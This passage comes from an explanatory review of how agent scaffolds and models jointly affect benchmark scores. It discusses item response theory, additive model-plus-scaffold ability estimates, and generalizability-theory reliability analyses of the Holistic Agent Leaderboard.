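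Ríos-García and colleagues nevertheless conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the models' scientific reasoning. Their best evidence comes from giving models the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps raised the success rate on routine workflows, but models improved on the tasks that required the most reasoning only when they received nearly the whole solution. This suggests that a little guidance is not enough for those tasks, but the experiment didn't test scaffolds with better tools, memory or checking.

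### Why the estimates differ

The studies disagree partly because they express their results differently. Gringras attributes 0.5% of the variance to scaffolds, but that is a share of all the variation in single safe-or-unsafe answers, and the factors in the study leave most of that variation unexplained. Even large effects look small on this scale. For example, Opus's three Level 2 scores on GAIA range from 56% to 84%, but the differences among them would account for only about 9% of the variation in its passes and failures. The Corral percentages are shares of the explained variance alone, so they are not directly comparable with Gringras's figure.

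Variance shares also depend on which models are included. Among the 15 Level 2 scores in the GAIA table, differences between models account for 75% of the variance, scaffolds for 13% and interactions for 13%. Without the two weaker models, Haiku and Sonnet, the remaining three have similar averages, so differences between models account for only 5% of the variance, scaffolds for 62% and interactions for 33%. The scaffold share is larger because the remaining models differ less, not because scaffolds have a larger effect. Corral's three models differ greatly in strength, which makes its scaffold share look small.

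The choice of scaffolds matters just as much. Leaving ReAct out of the GAIA table instead, so that all five models have the same tools under both remaining scaffolds, lowers the scaffolds' share from 13% to about 1%. This is close to the Corral figure, which also comes from scaffolds with identical tools. The interaction's share stays at about 12%. The largest average effects in these experiments therefore appear when a scaffold changes what the model can see or use, as when ReAct had different web tools or map-reduce lost the answer options.

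Scaffold effects have more room to appear on some tasks than on others. Most GAIA questions require the model to find information or read files, so a better search tool can turn a failure into a success. The safety questions contain everything the model needs. Gringras's ReAct scaffold offered only a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's own text, and the models used a tool in about a quarter of runs. In the other runs, ReAct was little more than a direct answer with a longer prompt, so one would expect a near-zero effect.

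When pooling published scores, the interaction is a bigger problem than the average scaffold effect, because an analyst can't remove it by adding the same correction to every model. The comparison of Starace's two planning scaffolds gives a rough estimate of its size. After subtracting the variance due to chance, the interaction has a variance of about 92, or a standard deviation of nearly 10 points. Without Haiku, the variance is about 15 and the standard deviation about 4 points. An analyst could defend either figure as a prior, and the choice would strongly affect how far partial pooling moves a score from an unfamiliar scaffold. Both may be wrong for many published scores, since those often come from laboratories' own scaffolds, such as Claude Code, which none of the three main experiments included.

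## Joining coding leaderboards by adding model and scaffold abilities

Public leaderboards are far from crossed designs. Each team chooses its own model and scaffold, so most combinations are missing, and two leaderboards may have hardly any systems in common. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) fills in the missing combinations on coding leaderboards by assuming that a system's ability is the sum of its model's ability and its scaffold's ability, with no interaction between the two.

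### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Their method extends item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. Students who sat different papers are hard to compare by their marks, because one paper may have been harder. Item response theory instead estimates an ability θ for each test-taker and a difficulty β for each question, both on one scale. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance p of a correct answer follows

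ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − β

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% with one more unit of ability and to 88% with two. NIST's mixed model for repeated runs has the same form.

*CWE-bench* (2026) fits a Rasch model to the results of 11 AI agents on 250 software-security tasks. In the fitted model, the four strongest agents have a 77% chance of solving a task of median difficulty, and the five weakest have a 42% chance. The difficulty of 66 tasks is above the strongest agent's ability, so that agent should fail each of them more than half the time.

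On agent benchmarks, as a textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab notes, the test-taker is normally a whole system. Ge and colleagues split the system's ability in two. For model m in scaffold s on task j,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ_m + θ_s − β_j

Exam researchers have long used a similar model for essays, where the mark depends on the examiner as well as the student. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* describes the many-facet Rasch model, in which the student's ability, the question's difficulty and the examiner's severity combine additively. In coding leaderboards, the scaffold takes the place of the examiner.

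### Predicting a pair that nobody has tested

Suppose two leaderboards use different tasks, and all the tasks on a leaderboard are equally hard. No system appears on both.

| Leaderboard | System | Tasks solved | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model A in scaffold S | 73% | 1.0 |
| 1 | Model B in scaffold T | 62% | 0.5 |
| 1 | Model C in scaffold S | 88% | 2.0 |
| 2 | Model A in scaffold T | 62% | 0.5 |
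| 2 | Model B in scaffold S | 27% | −1.0 |

On leaderboard 1, model A runs with scaffold S and model B with scaffold T. A leads by 0.5, which is A's advantage over B minus T's advantage over S. On leaderboard 2 the scaffolds are swapped, so A's lead of 1.5 is the sum of the two advantages. Model A is therefore 1.0 better than B, and scaffold T is 0.5 better than S.

Nobody has run model C in scaffold T. On leaderboard 1, this pair should have log-odds of 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5, a success rate of 92%. To predict its score on leaderboard 2, the analyst also needs the difference in difficulty between the two sets of tasks. Model A in T would have log-odds of 1.5 on leaderboard 1 but has 0.5 on leaderboard 2, so the tasks on leaderboard 2 are harder by 1.0 in log-odds. C in T should therefore have log-odds of 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 on leaderboard 2, a success rate of 82%.

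These predictions depend entirely on the assumption that model and scaffold effects add. If T suited A unusually well, so that A solved 82% on leaderboard 2 instead of 62%, the additive model would still fit all five scores perfectly. It would estimate A's advantage over B as 1.5 and predict 92% for C in T on leaderboard 2. The five scores determine five unknown quantities, so no score is left to test the assumption.

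The leaderboards must also share some models or scaffolds. Without overlap, the two sets of estimates have different frames of reference, as *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* explains for exam marking. Hardy and colleagues note that a hierarchical prior cannot make up for the missing overlap. The Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks in a related way, using whole-benchmark scores.

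Ge and colleagues combined results from four coding benchmarks. Systems fix real software projects in SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, complete command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and make programs run faster in GSO. After excluding tasks that no system solved, they estimated average difficulties of −0.87 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.41 for SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 for GSO. A system with a 50% chance of solving an average SWE-bench Pro task would have about a 78% chance on an average SWE-bench Verified task and 8% on an average GSO task.

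Estimated difficulty also includes faults in the tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in the original public version of SWE-bench Pro. Many of these had tests that required behaviour the instructions never mentioned. Any method that uses only passes and failures will rate a task as hard if its tests reject correct solutions.

### Tests on unseen pairs

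To test the additive model, Ge and colleagues hid the results of some systems and predicted them from the rest. Of the hidden systems, they kept only those whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data. This test was possible only on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, because on each of the other two benchmarks every model ran in a single fixed scaffold, which left no new model-scaffold pairs to predict.

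They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failed run. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so predictions that are all far too high can still have a perfect AUC.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Additive model | Upper bound |
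|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |

The baseline predicts each task's average solve rate, whichever system attempts it. The upper bound comes from an ordinary Rasch model that gives each system its own ability and is fitted to data that include the hidden results. The additive model comes close to that bound on both benchmarks.

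In another test, Ge and colleagues hid individual results instead of whole systems. The additive model's AUC was within 0.005 of the ordinary Rasch model's on all four benchmarks. The close match on SWE-bench Pro and GSO is not evidence for additivity, because the two models are nearly the same when there is only one scaffold.

### How much the tasks contribute

The baseline achieves AUCs of 0.852 and 0.839 without any information about the model or the scaffold. Its improvement over guessing is about four-fifths of the additive model's, so most of that improvement comes from knowing which tasks are hard. A more informative baseline for scaffold effects would include task difficulty and model ability but no scaffold ability, but Ge and colleagues do not report one for unseen pairs.

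Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on the 642 tasks of their repaired benchmark. Differences between tasks accounted for 31.7% of the variance in single outcomes, models for 2.65%, scaffolds for 0.29% and the interaction between models and scaffolds for 0.36%. Nearly all the rest was variation from run to run.

When tasks matter this much, a predictor can rank systems wrongly and still have a high AUC. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. One system solves 95% of the easy tasks and 15% of the hard ones, and another solves 90% and 10%. A predictor that orders these four groups correctly has an AUC of 0.91. If it ranks the worse system above the better one on both easy and hard tasks, its AUC is still 0.89. The additive model falls short of the upper bound by 0.019 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.012 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. These gaps are small, but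 they still allow mistakes of this kind.

The AUC also barely distinguishes between theories of how scaffolds work. Ge and colleagues tried several ways of combining the two abilities on SWE-bench Verified. Adding them gave an AUC of 0.939, while using only the larger or only the smaller each gave 0.937, even though these rules have very different implications. If only the larger ability counts, for example, a strong model performs equally well in every scaffold whose ability is lower than its own.

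The additive model's accuracy in predicting a system's overall ability is a better guide to rankings. On SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues predicted the abilities of 30 unseen model-scaffold pairs before giving them any tasks, and the average error was 0.79. An error of that size turns a 50% chance of success into 31% or 69%. It is also larger than the 0.33 spread among the top three models in the four-benchmark analysis.

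The prediction is still useful as a starting point, because a full run on SWE-bench Verified costs roughly $350 to $500 and the prediction is about as accurate as testing the new pair on ten random tasks. Ge and colleagues used it as a prior and then chose the most informative tasks to run next. After about 40 tasks, the prior no longer made much difference.

### The correlation of 0.974

Terminal-Bench 2.0 offers another check because its creators ran every model in Terminus 2, while other teams submitted results from their own scaffolds. Ge and colleagues estimated abilities from the Terminus 2 runs alone and found a correlation of 0.974 with the model abilities that the additive model estimated from all the data.

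They suggest that the correlation is so high partly because the benchmark has few scaffolds per model. Its 38 models appear in 112 model–scaffold pairs, an average of about three scaffolds per model, one of which is Terminus 2. These data constrain the additive model only lightly, so it can fit most systems well even if model and scaffold effects are not additive. The two sets of estimates also share the Terminus 2 runs, which alone would produce a strong correlation.

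Estimates of scaffold ability are less certain than estimates of model ability. Across the four benchmarks, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once. The estimated ability of such a scaffold is whatever part of its system's ability the model's other results do not explain, including the whole interaction between model and scaffold. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate these abilities accurately.

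*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) fitted a similar additive model to SWE-bench Verified scores for 20 model–scaffold combinations connected by shared models or scaffolds. The fit explained 98.9% of the variance. But with ten scaffolds and seven models, it had 16 free parameters for 20 scores, so even a fit to random numbers would explain about 79%.

The same study found interactions between models and scaffolds despite the close fit. Six of its nine tests were statistically significant, and two scaffolds, Agentless and one from the company EPAM, ranked in opposite orders with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Some of these differences may come from changes over time, because repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points.

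### Where the sum goes wrong

Some apparent interactions disappear on the log-odds scale. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, switching from the scaffold Pi to OpenCode raised the model Inkling from 84.1% to 91.6% and Kimi K3 from 96.0% to 97.7%. Inkling gained 7.5 points and Kimi K3, which had less room to improve, gained 1.7, but in log-odds the gains are about 0.7 and 0.6. Changing the scale cannot remove a reversal in the models' ranking, because the model with the higher percentage also has the higher log-odds.

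In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks and found large reversals in model rankings between scaffolds. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 scored 7.9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands but 30.2 points lower in Pi. If model and scaffold abilities were additive, the same model would lead in both scaffolds.

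Because every pair has a score, we can test predictions for missing pairs by leaving out each of the 20 pairs in turn and predicting it from the others. The table gives the average error of two methods. One adds model and scaffold effects, and the other averages the model's scores in its other three scaffolds.

| Benchmark | Model and scaffold effects (points) | Model average only (points) |
|---|---|---|
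| TUA-Bench | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| ALE-CLI | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |

Including the scaffold helped slightly on the first two benchmarks and made the predictions worse on the third. Adding the effects in log-odds gave a similar error of 7.8 points on Terminal-Bench 4. The largest miss was Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands, which was predicted to score 31% and scored 57%. Chance contributes to these errors because Terminal-Bench 4 has few tasks. A hierarchical prior like the one Ge and colleagues use would shrink uncertain scaffold effects towards zero, so they would distort the predictions less.

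Li and colleagues' records of individual runs suggest that the effects are not additive because a scaffold's design choice can hurt one model badly and hardly affect another. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, which can leave a run stuck, but GPT-6 Astra sets its own limits on most commands. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical errors. This ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command with a required part missing.

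In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds and found that switching scaffolds usually changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same system. The exceptions were particular pairings of model and scaffold. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another, so a single ability for OpenCode would be wrong for both. Hardy and colleagues also find interactions between models and scaffolds in a larger leaderboard.

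### Models trained with their own scaffolds

Ge and colleagues warn that the two abilities may stop being independent as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* already provides some evidence of this, reporting that models explore, search and run code 1.5 to 2 times as much in their makers' scaffolds as in a generic one, and score noticeably higher. Li and colleagues did not always find this advantage. In their experiment, Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude Opus 5 on two of three benchmarks, but OpenAI's Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra.

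Claude Code illustrates the risk of reusing an old scaffold estimate. Ge and colleagues estimated its ability at −0.71, among the lowest of the 72 scaffolds and below Terminus 2 at −0.49. Their only data on Claude Code came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Claude Opus 4.5 did better in several other scaffolds. On the later Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 scored about four points higher in Claude Code than in Terminus 2, although the additive estimates would have predicted a lower score in Claude Code.

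## Variance components in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The additive model leaves out the interaction between model and scaffold. Hardy and colleagues include it and estimate its size from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public collection of agent results that a Princeton University group maintains. Their data consist of 29,923 runs by 54 models under 13 scaffolds, on 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks.

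The Princeton group built the leaderboard because published agent scores were hard to compare. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of their chosen models in the same scaffold. They wrote software that can run different scaffolds on all nine, and spent about $40,000 on the first 21,730 runs.

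The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's results contain both a scaffold effect shared across models and an interaction between scaffold and model. On CORE-Bench Hard, which requires reproducing the results of scientific papers, a specialised scaffold beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons. On Online Mind2Web, which consists of tasks on live websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct.

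### Generalizability theory

Hardy and colleagues use generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and co-workers set out in a 1972 book on the dependability of behavioural measurements. In this theory, facets are the conditions of a measurement, such as the topic and the examiner of a school essay. A pupil's universe score is their average mark over all topics and examiners the analyst would accept as equivalent. Reliability, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in universe scores. The coefficient of 0.25 in *Safety Under Scaffolding* is a reliability of this kind.

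For AI agents, the facets are tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks. Within one benchmark, Hardy and colleagues write the chance p that model m in scaffold a solves task i as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β + u_i + u_m + u_a + u_im + u_ia + u_ma

β is the overall level, and each u is a random effect with its own variance. The first three effects are for the task, the model and the scaffold. The effect u_im allows a model to be unusually good at a particular task, and u_ia does the same for a scaffold. The last effect, u_ma, is the interaction between model and scaffold.

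Under the logistic formula, a run behaves as if the system had a hidden score, equal to its log-odds plus random noise, and succeeded whenever that score was above zero. The formula fixes the variance of the noise at π²/3, or about 3.29, so the analyst does not estimate it from the data.

### The reliability formula

Suppose every model attempts the same n_i tasks under the same n_a scaffolds. Hard tasks and weak scaffolds then lower every model's average equally, so u_i, u_a and u_ia cancel when the analyst compares two models. The reliability of the model ranking is

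V_M / (V_M + V_IM/n_i + V_MA/n_a + V_res/(n_i n_a))

V_M is the variance between models, averaged over tasks and scaffolds. V_IM is the variance of the interaction between task and model, and its contribution to the error in a model's average score shrinks as the evaluator adds tasks. V_MA is the variance of the interaction between model and scaffold, and its contribution shrinks only as the evaluator adds scaffolds. V_res is the remaining variance in a single run, and its contribution shrinks as the total number of runs grows.

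In an invented example, V_M, V_IM and V_MA are all 0.5, V_res is 3.29, and the evaluator can do at most 300 runs per model.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability | Reliability with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 150 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 25 | 12 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

With two scaffolds, the denominator is 0.5 + 0.003 + 0.25 + 0.011. Nearly all the error is the 0.25 from the interaction between model and scaffold, so adding tasks would hardly help. Spreading the same runs over six scaffolds cuts that term to 0.083. If scores are roughly normal, they rank two randomly chosen models correctly about 80% of the time with two scaffolds (reliability 0.65) and about 86% of the time with six (reliability 0.83). The calculation ignores the work of setting up each new scaffold, which may cost more than the runs.

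When the object of measurement is a system, scaffold effects and interactions move to the numerator:

(V_M + V_A + V_MA) / (V_M + V_A + V_MA + (V_IM + V_IA + V_res)/n_i)

If V_A and V_IA are also 0.5, a test of 150 tasks ranks systems with a reliability of 0.98. The same runs can therefore be excellent for choosing between products but mediocre for ranking the models inside them.

A third version applies when the score itself matters, as when a laboratory compares it with a safety threshold. Task difficulty and scaffold quality no longer cancel, so their variances are added to the error. With V_I at 5 and the other values as before, 150 tasks under two scaffolds give a reliability of 0.48 instead of 0.65. Hardy and colleagues estimated this version on the percentage scale, and it was close to zero for several of the nine benchmarks.

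### Systems and models

The table gives their posterior medians for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Models | Model–scaffold pairs | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 | 56 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 17 | 37 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 19 | 25 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 23 | 42 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
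| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 26 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 13 | 14 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 21 | 34 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 18 | 30 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 13 | 23 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Reliability is 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking systems but only 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models. At 0.148, two randomly chosen models would be in the right order about 63% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. Unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10, the gain on τ-bench Airline. The gain on Online Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, would be 0.005.

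GAIA shows where the difference comes from. In the fitted model, 28.0% of the variance comes from tasks, 19.4% from scaffolds, 4.2% from models and 7.9% from the interaction between models and scaffolds. Interactions with tasks account for another 13.8%, and the residual for 26.7%. For systems, the first three scaffold and model components add up to a signal of 31.5, and averaging over 165 tasks reduces the error to about 0.2. For models, the signal is only 4.2 and the interaction of 7.9 is error:

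4.2 / (4.2 + 7.9 + 0.2) = 0.34

This is close to the published median of 0.318, but it assumes one scaffold. With two, it would be 0.51. For the other benchmarks too, the published variance shares reproduce the model reliabilities only when n_a is 1, although every benchmark has two or three scaffolds. The reliability range of 0.148 to 0.841 therefore applies to scores from a single scaffold. If every model had run under all of its benchmark's scaffolds, the range would be roughly 0.26 to 0.93.

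Hardy and colleagues also estimate how closely the model rankings from two scaffolds agree when both use the same tasks. The median estimates range from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). The agreement formula has the same denominator as the reliability formula with one scaffold, and nearly the same numerator, so the two sets of figures almost coincide and the agreement figures don't independently confirm the low reliabilities. The intervals suggest that the two benchmarks differ, which fits Kapoor and colleagues' observation of a shared advantage on one benchmark and a split by model maker on the other.

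All of these reliabilities assume that the models being compared ran under the same scaffolds. If they did not, as is common with published scores, the reliability for GAIA falls to about

4.2 / (4.2 + 19.4 + 7.9 + 0.2) = 0.13

This figure is rough because the 19.4 comes from only two scaffolds. A non-Bayesian fit to the same data puts the scaffold share at 2.9%, which would make the reliability about 0.26. Either way, such a comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

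### Pooling the nine benchmarks

Two or three scaffolds per benchmark are very few, so Hardy and colleagues also fitted one statistical model to all nine benchmarks. It adds effects for the benchmark and for its combinations with models and scaffolds. These are the estimated standard deviations in log-odds:

| Source of variation | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 2.45 | 1.39–4.21 |
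| Task within benchmark | 2.41 | 2.25–2.58 |
| Task × scaffold | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |
| Task × model | 0.88 | 0.75–1.01 |
| Scaffold | 0.79 | 0.06–1.74 |
| Model | 0.78 | 0.52–1.07 |
| Benchmark × scaffold | 0.69 | 0.06–1.43 |
| Benchmark × model × scaffold | 0.55 | 0.24–0.79 |
| Benchmark × model | 0.52 | 0.12–0.80 |
| Model × scaffold | 0.36 | 0.05–0.61 |

The typical difference between scaffolds is about as large as that between models, but the interval for scaffolds is much wider because there are only 13 of them, compared with 54 models. Scaffolds also change which tasks a system solves, so two scaffolds with the same average score may succeed on different tasks. This interaction between task and scaffold is probably larger than the one between task and model.

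For a ranking meant to hold across benchmarks, a model's advantage on one particular benchmark counts as error. Call its variance V_BM, and let V_BMA be the variance of the part of the model–scaffold interaction that is specific to one benchmark. With n_b benchmarks, the reliability for unlimited tasks is

V_M / (V_M + V_BM/n_b + V_MA/n_a + V_BMA/(n_b n_a))

Squaring the standard deviations in the table gives 0.61 for V_M, 0.27 for V_BM, 0.13 for V_MA and 0.30 for V_BMA. With one scaffold, the reliability is 0.61/1.31, or 0.47, for one benchmark and 0.76 for nine. Hardy and colleagues, who allow for a limited number of tasks, project that reliability rises from 0.44 to 0.75 when an evaluator spreads the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one.

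The gain is large because adding benchmarks shrinks the contributions of V_BM and V_BMA. The contribution of V_MA stays the same, since a model that suits the chosen scaffold keeps its advantage on every benchmark. Even with unlimited benchmarks, one scaffold would give a reliability of about 0.82. By the same calculation, adding a second scaffold on all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from 0.76 to about 0.85.

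The projection is sensitive to V_MA, which the data determine poorly. With everything else fixed, moving the standard deviation of the model–scaffold interaction from one end of its interval to the other changes the nine-benchmark figure from 0.90 to 0.58.

Pooling could also reduce the cost of evaluation, which was more than $47,000 for all the runs in the data. Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark, costing $8,144, would give a reliability of 0.71. In a separate check, they repeatedly drew 15 tasks from each benchmark, and the resulting model rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from all tasks. This check used the same scaffolds throughout, so it supports using fewer tasks but not fewer scaffolds.

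When Hardy and colleagues removed CORE-Bench Hard and refitted the statistical model, the pooled reliability fell below 0.67. Most of that drop came from one scaffold, CORE-Agent, which separates the models especially clearly on that benchmark. The projected gain from adding benchmarks assumes that new ones will be about as informative as the existing nine, but there is little assurance of that when the reliability depends so much on one of them.

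### Comparison with outside benchmarks

Because a reliable ranking could still measure the wrong thing, Hardy and colleagues compared their estimated model abilities with results on four benchmarks outside the data. For two of these, HAL includes a related benchmark, which they removed before estimating the abilities. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ (the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) and used a simple average of each model's HAL scores as a baseline.

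| Outside benchmark | Models in common | τ, simple average | τ, estimated ability | Improvement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.29 (−0.56 to 1.11) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.29 (0.00 to 0.82) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.22 (−0.05 to 0.50) |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.53 (0.00 to 1.23) |

The estimated abilities agree better in all four cases, with an average τ of about 0.79 against 0.46. But every interval for the improvement includes zero, and three of the comparisons involve only six or seven models. The four results are also not independent, because they reuse the same HAL runs and some of the same models.

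The simple average is also a weak baseline, because only nine of the 54 models ran on every benchmark and averaging lowers the scores of models that ran on harder ones. Any method that adjusts for benchmark difficulty would correct this, so the improvement over the average is weak evidence that the scaffold terms in particular are right.

### How the leaderboard is connected

Most combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing from HAL. Hardy and colleagues give a general rule that such data can still separate two variance components when they include pairs of runs that share one grouping but not the other. For example, the same model must appear on several benchmarks to distinguish V_M from V_BM. Strength across all of them is then attributed to the model, and strength on only one to that combination of model and benchmark.

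For the whole leaderboard, the rule requires that the benchmarks be connected both by shared models and by shared scaffolds. Some model–scaffold pairs must also appear on more than one benchmark, and several models and scaffolds must attempt each task. HAL meets these conditions. Nine models ran on all nine benchmarks, and the general-purpose scaffold HAL Generalist ran on eight. The ninth, Online Mind2Web, shares the BrowserUse scaffold with AssistantBench, which links it to the rest.

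However, only HAL Generalist and BrowserUse ran on more than one benchmark. For the other 11 scaffolds, nobody can tell whether a model suits the scaffold in general or only on that benchmark. The separation of V_MA from V_BMA therefore depends on HAL Generalist and, to a much smaller extent, BrowserUse. The estimated general interaction between models and scaffolds mostly reflects which models do consistently well or badly in HAL Generalist. Treating this as typical of all scaffolds assumes that scaffolds are exchangeable, which cannot be tested with this network. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that the pooled analysis depends on this one scaffold.

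A connected network still cannot separate chance from the three-way interaction between task, model and scaffold. Suppose a strong system fails an easy task. The failure may be due to chance, or the scaffold may hide a file that this model needs for this task. Only repeat runs can distinguish the two, and HAL has few of them. Hardy and colleagues leave both in the residual.

This does little harm to the ranking formula because adding tasks averages out both, but it means an evaluator cannot tell how much rerunning the same tasks would help.

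### How much two scaffolds can reveal

In some benchmarks, very few models ran under more than one scaffold. USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, has 13 models but only 14 model–scaffold pairs across two scaffolds, so only one model ran under both. Only that model's results can be used to separate variation between models from variation due to their interaction with scaffolds.

Different fitting methods therefore give opposite results for USACO. One standard non-Bayesian method assigns 6.2% of the variance to models and none to the interaction, while another assigns none to models and 10.3% to the interaction. The main Bayesian analysis assigns 4.9% to models and 6.6% to the interaction. Much as with the lake temperatures, whose two variances appeared only as a sum, the split depends mostly on the method and the prior.

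In the data for SWE-bench Verified Mini, two models appear under both scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues gave every standard deviation the same prior, which implies a prior median of 0.5 for the reliability with one scaffold and unlimited tasks. The posterior median for this benchmark is 0.55, so the data barely changed the estimate. Two shared models is also fewer than expected, because Kapoor and colleagues had reported 12 comparisons between the two scaffolds on the same benchmark. One possible reason is that the data label the same model differently under different scaffolds, which would hide some of the overlap.

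The estimates for CORE-Bench Hard, SciCode, GAIA and Online Mind2Web rest on much more overlap, but more models cannot make up for having only two or three scaffolds. On most benchmarks, the comparison is between a general-purpose scaffold and one built for that benchmark, and a pair chosen for its contrast may differ more than two ordinary scaffolds would. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used HAL data on 18 models to estimate how much scaffolds affect performance, but they lacked the detail to say which parts of a scaffold were responsible. Without knowing this, it is hard to predict how an unfamiliar scaffold would behave.

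Some of the variation may come from faults in the evaluations. Kapoor and colleagues found that one scaffold for τ-bench Airline included examples from the benchmark in its prompt, and they excluded its results. Hardy and colleagues list this scaffold in their data. The leak could raise scores on particular tasks, and if some models copied from the examples more than others, it would also appear as an interaction. τ-bench Airline has the largest gain from unlimited tasks. Without it, the maximum gain would be about 0.06 instead of 0.10.

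On AssistantBench, the fault comes from conflicting instructions. Under the benchmark's instructions, the system should return a blank answer if it can't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions call for an explicit marker. Some models explained why they were abstaining, and the scoring treated the explanation as a wrong answer. This penalises cautious models in one scaffold, creating a model-scaffold interaction that has little to do with ability.

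The log-odds scale causes a different problem on very hard benchmarks. Every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks in SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, yet its model reliability of 0.811 is the second highest. The formula gives the chance error over 65 tasks a variance of 3.29/65, or 0.05. But passes and failures reveal less than the hidden scores would, especially when almost every run fails. If a model has a 5% chance on each task, the error variance of its estimated log-odds is about

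1 / (65 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.32

This is more than six times as large. The formula therefore overstates the reliability of very hard benchmarks and understates how much adding tasks would help. Hardy and colleagues advise treating their figures only as approximate bounds on how stable the rankings of percentage scores are.

Finally, reliability, like the variance shares in the GAIA experiment, depends on which models are included. A benchmark that reliably ranks a varied group of older models could fail to separate this year's best models, even with the same tasks and scaffolds.

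### Do scaffolds change rankings?

In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) seems to conclude the opposite, that rankings stay stable when the scaffold changes. The study covers eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Seven of the benchmarks come from HAL, with two scaffolds each, and the eighth, Terminal-Bench 2.0, supplies 23 of the scaffolds.

Ndzomga asked whether a leaderboard could keep its ranking with fewer tasks, and proposes keeping only those that 30% to 70% of past systems solved, since a task that nearly every system passes or fails does little to separate them. On most of the benchmarks, this rule removes 44% to 70% of the tasks.

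To test the rule under a change of scaffold, Ndzomga held out all systems with one scaffold, chose tasks using the others, and compared the systems' ranking on the chosen tasks with their ranking on the full benchmark. With the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark, the rank correlation averaged 0.92 and Kendall's τ averaged 0.80, so 90% of pairs were in the same order. Predictions of the actual scores were less accurate, explaining 65% of their variance. Averaged over all the methods, the rank correlation was 0.87, Kendall's τ was 0.73, and the predictions explained 50% of the variance.

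This test doesn't measure whether models keep their order when the scaffold changes, because both rankings contain the same systems and use results from the same runs. In the invented table of three models at the start, model A beat model B under scaffold 1 and lost to it under scaffold 2. A good subset of tasks would reproduce both results, so Ndzomga's test would show perfect stability despite the reversal.

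For Online Mind2Web, model rankings on about 95 tasks chosen by Ndzomga's rule have a rank correlation of 0.91 with rankings on all 300 tasks under a change of scaffold. Hardy and colleagues estimate agreement between scaffolds on how models rank at 0.151. Both can be true, because about 95 tasks are enough to find the best model within BrowserUse or within SeeAct, even if the best model differs between them. Hardy and colleagues' variance shares imply a reliability of about 0.91 for ranking models within one scaffold on 95 random tasks, which is consistent with Ndzomga's result.

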